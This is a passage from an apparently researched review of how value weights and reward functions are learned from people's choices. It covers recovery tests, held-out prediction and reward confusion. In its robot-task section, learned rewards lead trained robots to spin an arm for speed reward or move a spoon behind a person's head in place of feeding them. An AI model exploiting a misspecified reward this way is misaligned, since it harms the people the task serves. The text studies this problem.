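The remaining disagreement comes from the grounding. Combining the learned grounding with the planted weights did not raise agreement, which was 98.7% to 99.5%. A neural network had to approximate scores that follow rules such as "containing a fire is good unless there is no fire", and it got some of them slightly wrong.

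The visitation error was below 0.005 for every agent, but an error just under that bound would still mean that two agents differed in about a tenth of their moves. The measure averages over 2,000 state-action pairs, and an agent can reach at most 50 of them in one run, so even two agents that never took the same action in the same state would have an error of only 0.05. The recovered weights suggest that far fewer than a tenth of the moves differed.

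### Roadworld

The second setting is the road network mentioned earlier, which covers part of Shanghai and has 714 segments. The drivers have three values: sustainability, which depends on fuel; efficiency, which depends on travel time; and comfort, which is lower on faster roads. Each driver always takes the route with the highest weighted total of these values.

The visitation error was exactly zero for all ten drivers in every repetition. Apart from ties, the learned weights led to the same route from every starting point. Many of the weights were still wrong:

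| Planted (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered | Largest error | Agreement on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 0.02 | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 0.22 | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 0.15 | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| (0.33, 0.67, 0) | (0.286, 0.667, 0.047) | 0.05 | 99.6% |
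| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 0.14 | 97.8% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.941, 0.004, 0.055) | 0.06 | 99.0% |
| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | (0.615, 0.007, 0.377) | 0.06 | 98.6% |
| (0.33, 0, 0.67) | (0.409, 0.017, 0.574) | 0.10 | 98.1% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 0.02 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel at all and cares twice as much about time as about comfort. According to the learned weights, this driver cares somewhat about fuel and cares about time and comfort almost equally.

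With the planted weights, the learned grounding ranked every test pair correctly, so all the disagreement in the table comes from the learned weights.

The measures also rank the drivers differently. The driver with equal weights and the driver in the third row both reach 98.3% agreement, although their largest errors are 0.02 and 0.15, respectively. This is possibly because the recovered weights are averages over ten runs. If the weights were too high in some runs and too low in others, their average could be nearly right even though each run ranked some pairs wrongly. The paper doesn't report the spread of the weights, so readers can't check this.

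### Correlated values and deterministic drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute these errors to the correlation between sustainability and efficiency described earlier, which lets the learner move weight from one to the other without changing any route. The pattern of errors supports this explanation, because the sum of the two weights is off by 0.075 for the driver in the second row and by no more than 0.025 for the others, even where the individual weights are badly wrong.

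The correlation is far from perfect, though, and part of it exists because all three costs are proportional to the length of the segment. Per unit of length, a residential road uses more fuel and takes more time than a primary road, as their explanation suggests. But a tertiary road uses the least fuel of all and takes more than three times as long as a primary road. Sustainability and efficiency therefore conflict on some trips, and a driver's choices on those trips contain information about the split.

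The way the agents choose probably matters at least as much. The firefighters choose stochastically, so any change in their weights shifts the probabilities of their actions, and a learner that knows those probabilities exactly can detect the shift. The Roadworld drivers always take the best route, so a region of weights fits their choices, as it did for the driver with three routes. Correlation widens this region, but the region would exist even without correlation.

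The learner also stops moving once it reaches the region, because it changes the weights in proportion to the differences in visits, and those are zero there. The weights it returns therefore depend on where it started and how large its steps were.

The two-route driver shows how the amount of randomness affects the estimate. With 1,000 trips and a known β of 1, the standard error of the efficiency weight is about 0.06. If β is 10, the driver makes fewer mistakes, but each is more informative, and the standard error falls to 0.006. If β is 1,000, the driver takes the highway every time, and the learner can again infer only that the weight is below 0.73.

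Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did not test stochastic drivers in Roadworld or deterministic agents in Firefighters, so their results can't separate the effect of correlation from that of deterministic choice. In theory, stochastic drivers should let the learner recover the weights in Roadworld, given exact policies and enough search steps. The documentation for the software package econirl includes a similar set-up, *Route choice on a synthetic road network*, in which simulated drivers have planted weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 and choose stochastically because their tastes vary randomly. According to the documentation, all three weights can be identified from their routes because the features differ from road to road.

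Both results also depend on unusually good data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the learner the agents' exact policies, from which it computed the expected visits, whereas anyone studying real drivers would have to estimate them from a limited number of trips. Because the learner already had the exact policies, more trips would not remove the Roadworld errors. The near-perfect Firefighters result does not show how many trajectories the learner would need. In their study of simulated societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the learner comparisons of sampled trajectories instead.

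### Parameter recovery in cognitive modelling

Psychologists use the same test and call it parameter recovery. They fit models to people's choices and interpret the fitted numbers as facts about those people, such as how fast they learn. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) advise researchers to check that their method can recover such numbers from simulated data before interpreting them. If recovery is poor, either the code has a bug, which Wilson and Collins call fairly likely from their own experience, or the experiment is too weak to measure what the researcher wants to know.

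Simulations should cover the range of parameters that matters for real data. If researchers have already fitted the model to people, they should use the range of those estimates. If not, they can take the range from earlier studies or, if the model is new, try as wide a range as possible. Value weights are easy to cover, since they lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's consistency needs a realistic range too.

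In one example, Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 players, each making 1,000 choices between two slot machines that pay out 20% and 80% of the time. Each player has a learning rate, which sets how strongly a new result changes the player's estimate of a machine, and a consistency parameter β like the driver's. Both values varied across players. Wilson and Collins recovered β best when it was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, their estimates of the learning rate were also worse.

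They also advise researchers to plot the recovered values against the planted ones instead of relying on the correlation. If every estimate were too high by exactly 0.2, the correlation would still be perfect. A plot would show the shift, and also whether recovery worked for small values but failed for large ones.

Another check is whether the recovered parameters trade off against each other. If they are correlated even though the planted ones vary independently, the method is confusing them. Value weights that sum to one need more care, because an error in one weight always forces an opposite error in the others, so it is important to see which weights the error shifts between. In Roadworld, most of it shifted between sustainability and efficiency.

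In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), when the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with it and depended mainly on the amount of noise in the choices. A researcher who used this model to compare two groups of people could therefore report a difference in learning when one group was merely less consistent. The estimates of the noise had almost no bias.

More parameters make recovery harder. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people weigh their own payoff against a stranger's. Participants also predicted each other's choices. Erratic predictions could mean that a participant expected the other person to choose erratically, or that the participant predicted inconsistently. Stanley and colleagues used a single parameter for both because the short series of games gave too little data to separate them. A longer list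 of values would also require more data, so success with the two values in Firefighters is weak evidence that the same method would work with many.

**Telling models apart.** A method can recover the parameters of the right model and still be unable to tell that model from the other candidates. Wilson and Collins recommend testing for this too, with a check called model recovery. The researcher simulates agents from each candidate model, fits every candidate to each agent's behaviour, and counts how often the model that generated the behaviour fits best. The comparison has to penalise models with more parameters, because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit.

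Wilson and Collins simulated slot-machine players using five models, ranging from random button-pressing to a mixture of learning and habit, and tested whether fitting could identify the model behind each player's choices. When the choices could be very noisy, the method identified the mixture correctly only 30% of the time. Reducing the noise made the models much easier to tell apart. They also calculated the probability that the best-fitting model was the true one, which is what a researcher with real data needs. Assuming that all five models were equally likely beforehand, this probability was 97% for the mixture but only 54% for random button-pressing, because noisy players of other kinds often looked random.

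*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* applies both checks to two models of why anxious people extend a bad experience to similar things. The researchers simulated 120 data sets with each model, using the range of parameters from their real participants but leaving out the extreme 5% at each end. The correlation between planted and recovered values was 0.75 for the first model's single parameter and above 0.9 for every parameter of the second. They identified the correct model in 101 of the 120 data sets simulated with the first model and 104 of the 120 simulated with the second.

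A similar test for value systems would include drivers who choose by a weighted sum of their values, drivers who consider their values in strict order, and drivers who act from habit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted only weighted sums, so their results don't show whether their method would detect a driver who chooses in another way.

### Agents that share the learner's assumptions

Wilson and Collins warn that successful recovery is a best case. The simulated agents follow the model exactly, and real people almost certainly don't.

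*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls a problem well-specified if some reward function available to the learner would reproduce the agent's behaviour, and misspecified otherwise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes two sources of misspecification. The agent may choose by a different rule from the one the learner assumes, or the learner's functions may be too simple to represent the truth. If the assumed rule is wrong, the learner still arrives at a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's.

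The agents that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated met all the assumptions of the weighted-sum model described earlier, including a shared grounding. The learner had other advantages too:

- The agents had no values or goals that were missing from its list.
- The learner used the agents' own rule for choosing. In Roadworld, the visitation error of exactly zero implies that the learner's simulated drivers were deterministic too, since a stochastic driver would sometimes take a worse road.
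- The comparisons used to learn the grounding contained no human error.

Success under these conditions shows that the program can find the weights of an agent that fits its assumptions, but not that people fit them. Failure is more informative, because a program that can't recover the weights of ideal drivers on a given road network is unlikely to recover those of real drivers there.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its test. It models people who plan further ahead in some situations than in others. On a driving task, its simulated agents had a shift in planning depth of 0.27, and the method recovered 0.28. But those agents used the model's own policies. The paper says that telling a real change in planning depth from a change in how noisily people choose would require independently generated agents.

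### Tests that break the assumptions

Researchers can make the test harder by planting weights in an agent that violates one of the learner's assumptions. The Firefighters test with a learned grounding was a mild version, because the learner had to find the weights using slightly wrong scores. An error of at most 0.002 is reassuring, but the scores were already nearly right.

A learner can also recover the wrong weights when the agent chooses by a different rule than the learner assumes. Suppose the driver with a weight of 2/3 and a β of 1 also takes the highway out of habit, which has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the highway's total. The log odds of taking the highway rise from 0.07 to 0.17. A learner whose model leaves out the habit attributes the extra highway trips to a stronger concern for fuel and estimates an efficiency weight of 0.58. Data from more trips would reduce the uncertainty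 around this estimate without correcting it.

Wilson and Collins gave their simulated players a preference for the slot machine on one side, then fitted a model without that preference. This made their estimates of both the learning rate and the consistency parameter less accurate. When they added the side preference to the model, they recovered all the parameters much more accurately, even though the preference was of no scientific interest.

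*Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a wider range of irrational behaviour by changing the equation that defines optimal behaviour. When the learner treated systematically irrational agents as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess. With the correct model of the irrationality, the learner could infer more about the reward function from these agents than from a perfectly rational one.

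Assuming the wrong β does less damage than some other errors. If the learner leaves the overall size of the estimated weights free, a wrong β mostly changes that size, and rescaling the weights to sum to one removes the error. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantees for acting on a learned reward function still hold under a wrong β or other misspecification, with an additional error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour.

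A driver might judge each route by its worst score instead of a weighted sum of its scores. The city's worst score is −2.0, the highway's is −2.1 and the country road's is −2.5, so the driver takes the city. A learner that assumes a weighted sum concludes that the efficiency weight is above 0.73. This fits the choice, but the driver has no such weight. Offering the driver a new route that scores −1.0 on efficiency and −2.1 on sustainability would reveal the mistake. Anyone with an efficiency weight above 0.73 would switch to it, but this driver would stay with the city.

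Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people may not combine values in a weighted sum. They suggest that a driver might generally favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They leave such agents to future work. Simulating one in Roadworld would show what single set of weights the learner returns and whether the visitation error reveals a problem.

If the learner's list of values leaves out something the agent cares about, the learner may adjust the other weights to account for its effect. In Roadworld, the comfort cost of a primary road is 30 times that of a residential road of the same length. A driver who values comfort therefore avoids some fast roads, and a learner with no comfort value could wrongly infer that the driver is indifferent to time.

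Stanley and colleagues describe the same problem in experiments where people divide money. If a model has no term for altruism, a person's concern for others shows up as a dislike of inequality. The estimates can be stable across data sets and still be misleading. When people divide a fixed sum and start with the larger share, every coin they give away both helps the other person and reduces inequality, so their choices can't show which of the two they care about. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew the payoffs at random, so that helping the other person sometimes increased inequality, and compared 526 possible formulas for people's preferences instead of assuming one.

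## Predicting choices that people make

Researchers can't assign known value weights to real people, so they usually test a learned value system by using it to predict people's choices. Whether 80% accuracy is impressive depends on which choices they tested, how well simpler methods do, and how consistently people choose.

### Accuracy, likelihood and calibration

Accuracy is the share of choices in which the person took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. It does not depend on how high that probability was.

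Suppose the driver who chooses between the city and the highway has a consistency parameter β of 10 and an efficiency weight w, so the log odds of taking the highway are 10(0.8 − 1.1w). Two models estimate different values of w. The driver takes the highway on seven of ten new trips.

| | Model A | Model B | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency weight | 0.65 | 0.46 | none |
| Predicted probability of the highway | 70% | 95% | 50% |
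| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% on average |
| Log-likelihood | −6.1 | −9.3 | −6.9 |

Both models favour the highway every time, so both are right seven times out of ten. The log-likelihood separates them. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices the driver actually made, and a result closer to zero is better. For model A, this is

7 × ln(0.7) + 3 × ln(0.3) = −6.1

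The ten choices are about 25 times as probable under model A as under model B. Model B does worse than a coin flip because it gave each of the three trips through the city a probability of only 5%.

Model B is also badly calibrated. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, researchers group the predictions by probability and compare each group with what happened, which takes far more than ten trips to do reliably. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since a model that gives the highway a 70% probability on every trip can be perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't distinguish between trips.

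Accuracy also can't detect a wrong β, because changing β never changes which route has the higher total. Likelihood and calibration can detect it, but a poor result on either may come from a wrong β, wrong weights or both.

### Which choices to hold out

What a test on held-out choices can establish depends on how researchers select them.

| Held out | What a good score supports |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly selected choices by the same people | The model describes how these people choose between options like these |
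| Later choices by the same people | They still choose that way after some time |
| All the choices of some people | The model also applies to people it has not seen |
| Choices of a new kind | The model still works when the options differ from those in training |

Random selection is the most common method and the easiest test to pass, because the held-out choices closely resemble the ones used in training.

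When testing on new people, the researcher doesn't know their weights in advance. The researcher can use the average weights of the people in the training data, or estimate each new person's weights from a few of their choices and predict the rest. The second method mainly tests whether the grounding suits new people, because the weights are fitted to each person.

New kinds of choices can reveal errors that more choices of the old kinds would miss, just as adding the country road narrowed the range of weights that fit the driver's choices.

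### What a value model should beat

The weakest baseline is a coin flip, which gets half of two-way choices right. A model that always predicts the more popular option can do much better if most people agree. Comparing the learned value system with a rule based on a single value, such as "take the cheapest train", shows whether the other values improve the predictions.

Another baseline for a model of one person's choices is a model fitted to someone else's. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and how long they had waited. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's choices and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs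 of patients. On average, the models of two different people agreed on 73% to 75% of the pairs. A model that predicts three quarters of someone's choices may therefore have learned only what most people have in common.

Researchers should also compare a value model with flexible models that use the same information without any named values. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues did this in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), using the kidney data from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. They trained each model on 70% of a person's choices, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times with different splits.

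| Model | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features) | 90% | 89% |
| Their own model, which can apply a threshold to each feature before adding | 90% | 90% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% |

The simple weighted sum predicted choices at least as well as the more flexible methods. But several quite different descriptions of how people decide were almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), 10 of 20 people described making kidney decisions using thresholds or other non-linear rules, which a plain weighted sum can't represent exactly.

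### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, so even a perfect model would get some of their choices wrong. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues showed participants the same six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed data from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, which showed each pair twice per session.

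Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer. In the second study, it was 99.0% to 99.6% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 85.8% to 87.9% for the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

A model that always makes the same prediction for the same question can do no better than predict each person's more frequent answer, so its accuracy on the controversial pairs can't exceed about 86% to 88%. This limit is higher than the rate at which people repeat their answers. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only 76% of the time, so a good model can predict a person's answer better than their own previous answer does.

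Stability slightly overstates the limit because researchers identify the usual answer after seeing all the answers. Someone who answered by flipping a coin on 20 occasions would have an average stability of about 59%, although nobody could expect to predict more than half of the answers.

Stability averaged 93% across all six pairs in the second study. If the other pairs of patients were about as hard as these six, the 90% accuracy that Cousins and colleagues reached would leave little room for improvement. But the other pairs may have been easier or harder, because Boerstler and colleagues chose the six to be especially easy or especially controversial.

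**Close decisions.** Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and calculated a total for each patient. People's answers were less stable when the two totals were close. On the controversial pairs, the correlation between stability and the difference in totals was 0.43. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one pair, for example, they took an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that people were inconsistent because they answered too quickly.

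A Boltzmann-rational person would show the same pattern. A good model should therefore predict probabilities near 50% for close decisions, and log-likelihood rewards it for doing so. Close decisions also make learning weights difficult. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these decisions carry the most information about where a person switches from one option to the other, but people make them least consistently.

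**Changes between sessions.** Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, only about six percentage points more than models of different people.

Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 choices per session. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a person who always followed the same rules and fitted models to that person's choices in the same way. These models agreed on 88% to 89% of the pairs. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of seven to nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person never made mistakes, and a person who sometimes did would also produce a gap, even with constant weights. A simulated person with realistic errors would have been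 a better comparison.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with many more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They analysed responses from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients described by eight features. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

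They divided the participants by how stable their answers were and how closely models fitted to different sessions agreed. The most unstable group had 153 people and the most stable had 147. A neural network trained on 80% of each person's choices and tested on the rest had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the most unstable group. A single accuracy figure for everyone would hide this difference.

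They also trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four sessions they trained on, the error rate in the most unstable group rose significantly as more questions separated the test from the training. Random splits would miss this because they mix earlier and later choices.

The decline could mean that people's values changed, that they learned what they thought by answering, or that they got tired. Many of the more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or may have formed a clearer view, which would make their later answers better. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Until researchers know, they can't tell whether a model that fails to predict the later answers misrepresents the person's values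 or is just out of date.

### Train journeys in Switzerland

In their 2025 study of train travel, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested value-system learning on survey data from 388 people in Switzerland. Each person chose nine times between two train connections, for a total of 3,492 choices. The connections differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the time between trains).

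The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices. A faster connection is better for time efficiency, and a cheaper one is better for cost efficiency. A connection is more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of comparisons where neither connection was better on both, the researchers left comfort undefined and let the program score it freely.

The program learned the grounding and the weights together. It prioritized ranking the connections correctly on each value wherever the researchers had defined the ranking, and it made no errors there. Within that limit, it adjusted the scores and the weights to fit people's choices.

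Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their measure of fit representativeness:

representativeness = average over all people of (choices matched ÷ choices made)

A choice counts as matched if the person took the connection with the higher total, however small the difference. Representativeness is therefore the accuracy of predicted choices, with every person weighted equally. It does not measure how good the predicted probabilities are.

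With a single set of weights for everyone, the model matched 80.7% of the choices. It put about 99% of the weight on comfort and almost none on time or cost.

Taken literally, this would mean that Swiss travellers hardly care how long a journey takes or what it costs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect instead that the program exploited the 28% of comparisons in which nothing constrained its comfort scores. Neural networks computed the scores from the features of the connections. If the comfort network used price and travel time, as the description suggests, its score could have favoured the cheaper or faster train in those comparisons.

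We can't tell from the overall figure how much this mattered. Suppose comfort alone determined the predictions. If the model matched every choice in the undefined comparisons, it must have matched about 73% of the others to reach 80.7% overall. If it matched only half of the undefined ones, it must have matched about 93% of the others. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of comparison would settle this.

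**Three value systems.** The researchers then let the program divide people into groups with different weights. Two groups raised the match only to 81.5%. They preferred three groups, which raised it to 84.5%:

| Group | People | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 3 | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

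These are averages over ten runs from different random starting points. The undefined comfort comparisons are still a problem here, since two thirds of the people are in a group that supposedly cares almost only about comfort.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scored the model on the same choices they had fitted it to, and they describe no separate test set. The 80.7% and 84.5% figures therefore measure how well the model fits those choices, not how well it would predict new ones.

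Three weights leave little room for memorising choices, but each grounding network has roughly 900 adjustable numbers, which the program tuned partly to fit people's choices. Using groups gives another advantage, because the program puts each person in the group that best matches their nine choices. Even with random guessing, the best of three sets of guesses would match 64% of a person's nine choices on average, compared with 50% for a single set. Some of the 3.8-point gain from using three groups may therefore be due to chance. A fairer test would train the program and select each person's group using six of their choices, then predict the other three.

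The researchers also tried several ways of fitting one model for everyone to the same choices, again without holding out any data.

| Version | Choices matched | Weights (time, cost, comfort) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learn the grounding first, then only the weights | 75.0% | not reported |
| Learn both together, with priority for the grounding (the main version) | 80.7% | (0, 0, 0.99) |
| Learn both together, with only a weak penalty for grounding errors | 89.5% | (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) |
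| Learn a single score with no named values | 96.4% | none |

The match improves as the program gets more freedom to change what the scores mean. In the version that matched 89.5%, the "time" score agreed with the definition of time efficiency in only 64% of comparisons, so its weight of 0.15 can hardly be interpreted as a weight on time. The first version's weights are the easiest to interpret because choices could not influence the grounding, but that version had the lowest match.

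The 96.4% is weak evidence for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' conclusion that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, though the conclusion may be true. It should be hard for a single score to match nearly all the choices of 388 people with different tastes, and those people may not be that consistent themselves. The network may have memorised many of the choices, which would be easier because different people compared different pairs of trips. Its accuracy on held-out choices would show how much of the gap between 80.7% and 96.4% is due to memorisation.

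The study doesn't report how well simple rules, such as always taking the cheaper or the faster train, predict choices. It also has no repeated questions from which to estimate how consistently people choose.

**Reasons for travelling.** The survey recorded why people were travelling, but the program did not use this information. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cares most about time, compared with 9% of all participants, or about 20 people instead of the expected 8. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that cares most about cost, compared with 8% overall, but this difference is only about three people. The result for business travellers is better evidence that the groups reflect something real than the in-sample match is, although it supports only the broad difference between the groups and not the exact weights.

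In a 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that a value system with high representativeness may still describe people's behaviour poorly, because the recorded comparisons may include few options close to what people would actually do. They propose also asking people to compare trajectories that the learned policies produce.

### Comparing choices with written reasons

Someone may support a solar energy scheme to protect the environment, to save money, or both. Their choice doesn't show why, but their explanation might.

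*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to estimate how people rank their values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended the work. Both papers use a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In spring 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or investing in energy storage. They could also explain their choices, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations in all.

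Four annotators marked the values that appeared in these explanations. The researchers used the five most frequent values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

They compared several ways of ranking the values for each person:

- **Choices only.** A table lists which values are relevant to which policies, based on whether at least 20 explanations of a policy mention the value. A value's score is the number of points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to.
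- **Explanations only.** A value's score is the number of times it appears in the person's explanations.
- **Combined.** The method starts with the choices. If a person's explanations conflict with the table or with the resulting ranking, it removes links between policies and values that the person did not mention and calculates the scores again. Mentions in the explanations also break ties.

Suppose a resident gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. The choices-only method then gives cost-effectiveness 100 points, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies in the table, so it gets 100 points and ranks first or joint first for every resident, however they divide their points.

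To check the estimated rankings, two evaluators who knew about values and this survey read people's choices and explanations without seeing the rankings. For each pair of values, they judged which one mattered more to the person, or whether both mattered equally. They answered that they did not know in 281 of 1,047 cases.

Both evaluators gave a definite answer in 269 cases, but they agreed in only 122 of them, or 45%. Cohen's kappa was 0.247, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two informed readers disagree more often than they agree, their judgements are a poor substitute for the truth. The researchers therefore based their main comparison on the 122 cases where the evaluators agreed, which may also be the easiest.

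Liscio and colleagues report that, in those cases, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method that used only choices. The method that used only explanations did almost as well as the combined one, so adding choices to explanations helped little.

Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31 for the same survey and number of judgements. Neither paper explains the change, but their tables of relevant values differ. The 2022 table links cooperation to large-scale energy generation, although only 17 explanations of that policy mention cooperation, below the threshold of 20. The later table leaves this link out.

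The ratio is large mainly because the choices-only method did badly. No method can match more than 100% of the judgements, so a ratio of 2.64 means the choices-only method matched at most 38%. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match about 33%. A method that learned weights from people's choices, instead of using one fixed table for everyone, might have done much better.

The test also favoured methods that use explanations, because the evaluators read the same explanations before judging. The researchers selected pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, so the results don't show how often each method would be right overall.

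A more basic doubt is also whether people's explanations reveal their values. The researchers rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people treat what they value as a reason when they deliberate. This makes explanations relevant evidence, but people may leave out a reason that seems obvious or give one that sounds better than their real one. If someone's choices and explanations conflict, either at least one of them is a poor guide to the person's values or the method has misinterpreted them, but the conflict does not show which.

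Liscio and colleagues suggest resolving conflicts between people's choices and their explanations by going back to those people. They simulated this with a language model that learned to recognise values in the explanations. At each step, the model received the correct labels for another 5% of participants, starting with those whose choices and explanations conflicted most. This worked no better than selecting participants at random. One reason may be that the method tended to select people who had written very little. A ranking of values based on few words is mostly ties, so it differs greatly from one based on choices.

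Neither study had its participants judge whether the estimated rankings were right. Liscio and colleagues think that asking them would be the most effective way to improve the evaluation.

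## How accurate predictions can come from the wrong values

A model can predict held-out choices well and still be wrong about the values behind them. One reason is the ambiguity described earlier, which even unlimited data would not remove. Learners also go wrong when the right answer is available. Tests on held-out choices often miss these errors because whatever misled the learner in training is also present in those choices.

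### Features that stand in for the real one

Suppose a driver wants to save fuel, and every fuel-efficient route in their records also avoids the city centre. A learner whose features include both fuel use and distance from the centre can explain the driver's choices with either one. If it picks distance, it will still predict held-out trips correctly, because the fuel-efficient routes in those trips also avoid the centre. Its predictions will fail only when the city opens a fuel-efficient route through the centre.

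*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake "reward confusion" and describes a related one in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so a program that should learn to get the coin can learn to run right instead.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward function for each task, so they could generate as many preferences as they liked. They recorded trajectories of varying quality by making a skilled program act at random some of the time, then used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of 52,326 pairs. A neural network learned a reward function from these labels. They tested the learned reward function on 1,770 pairs from separate trajectories, trained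 a robot to maximise it, and compared this robot with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the learned reward function gave the worse robot the higher total reward. In the feeding task, it gave 277 to the robot whose true reward was −27 and 124 to the robot whose true reward was 129. The robots' training had therefore worked, and the learned reward function was at fault.

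In most of the recorded feeding trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learner could use the signed difference between the two positions instead of the distance between them. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the resulting reward function gave a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head than for feeding them.

The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the training data, so the learner gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered for ordinary trajectories, but the arm could spin fast enough to earn more learned reward from speed than from reaching the target.

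Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, because there the learner misused a feature that does matter, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

Leaving out relevant features can be just as harmful. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the learner could observe everything that affected the preferences, but only 4% of the time when it couldn't observe the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was necessary only for learning the goal.

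These networks worked with low-level inputs such as joint angles and forces, while a learner that uses a weighted sum of three named values has far fewer stand-ins to choose from. Tien and colleagues' results offer some support for using such high-level features. On the scratching task, the robot still performed badly with more data, a larger network or perfect preferences, but adding a feature that recorded whether it had scratched the itch helped a lot. However, a learned grounding can also contain stand-ins, which may be why almost all the weight in the train study went to comfort.

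### When the assumed rule of choice is wrong

Most programs that learn from comparisons of short clips of behaviour assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They measure this by regret, which for environments without chance is

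regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that the agent can still earn from a given state.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each start with the agent five steps from the goal. In one clip, the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, it takes two steps away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
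| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

If people compare sums, they should be indifferent between the clips. If they instead compare regret, with Boltzmann noise in their choices, they should prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

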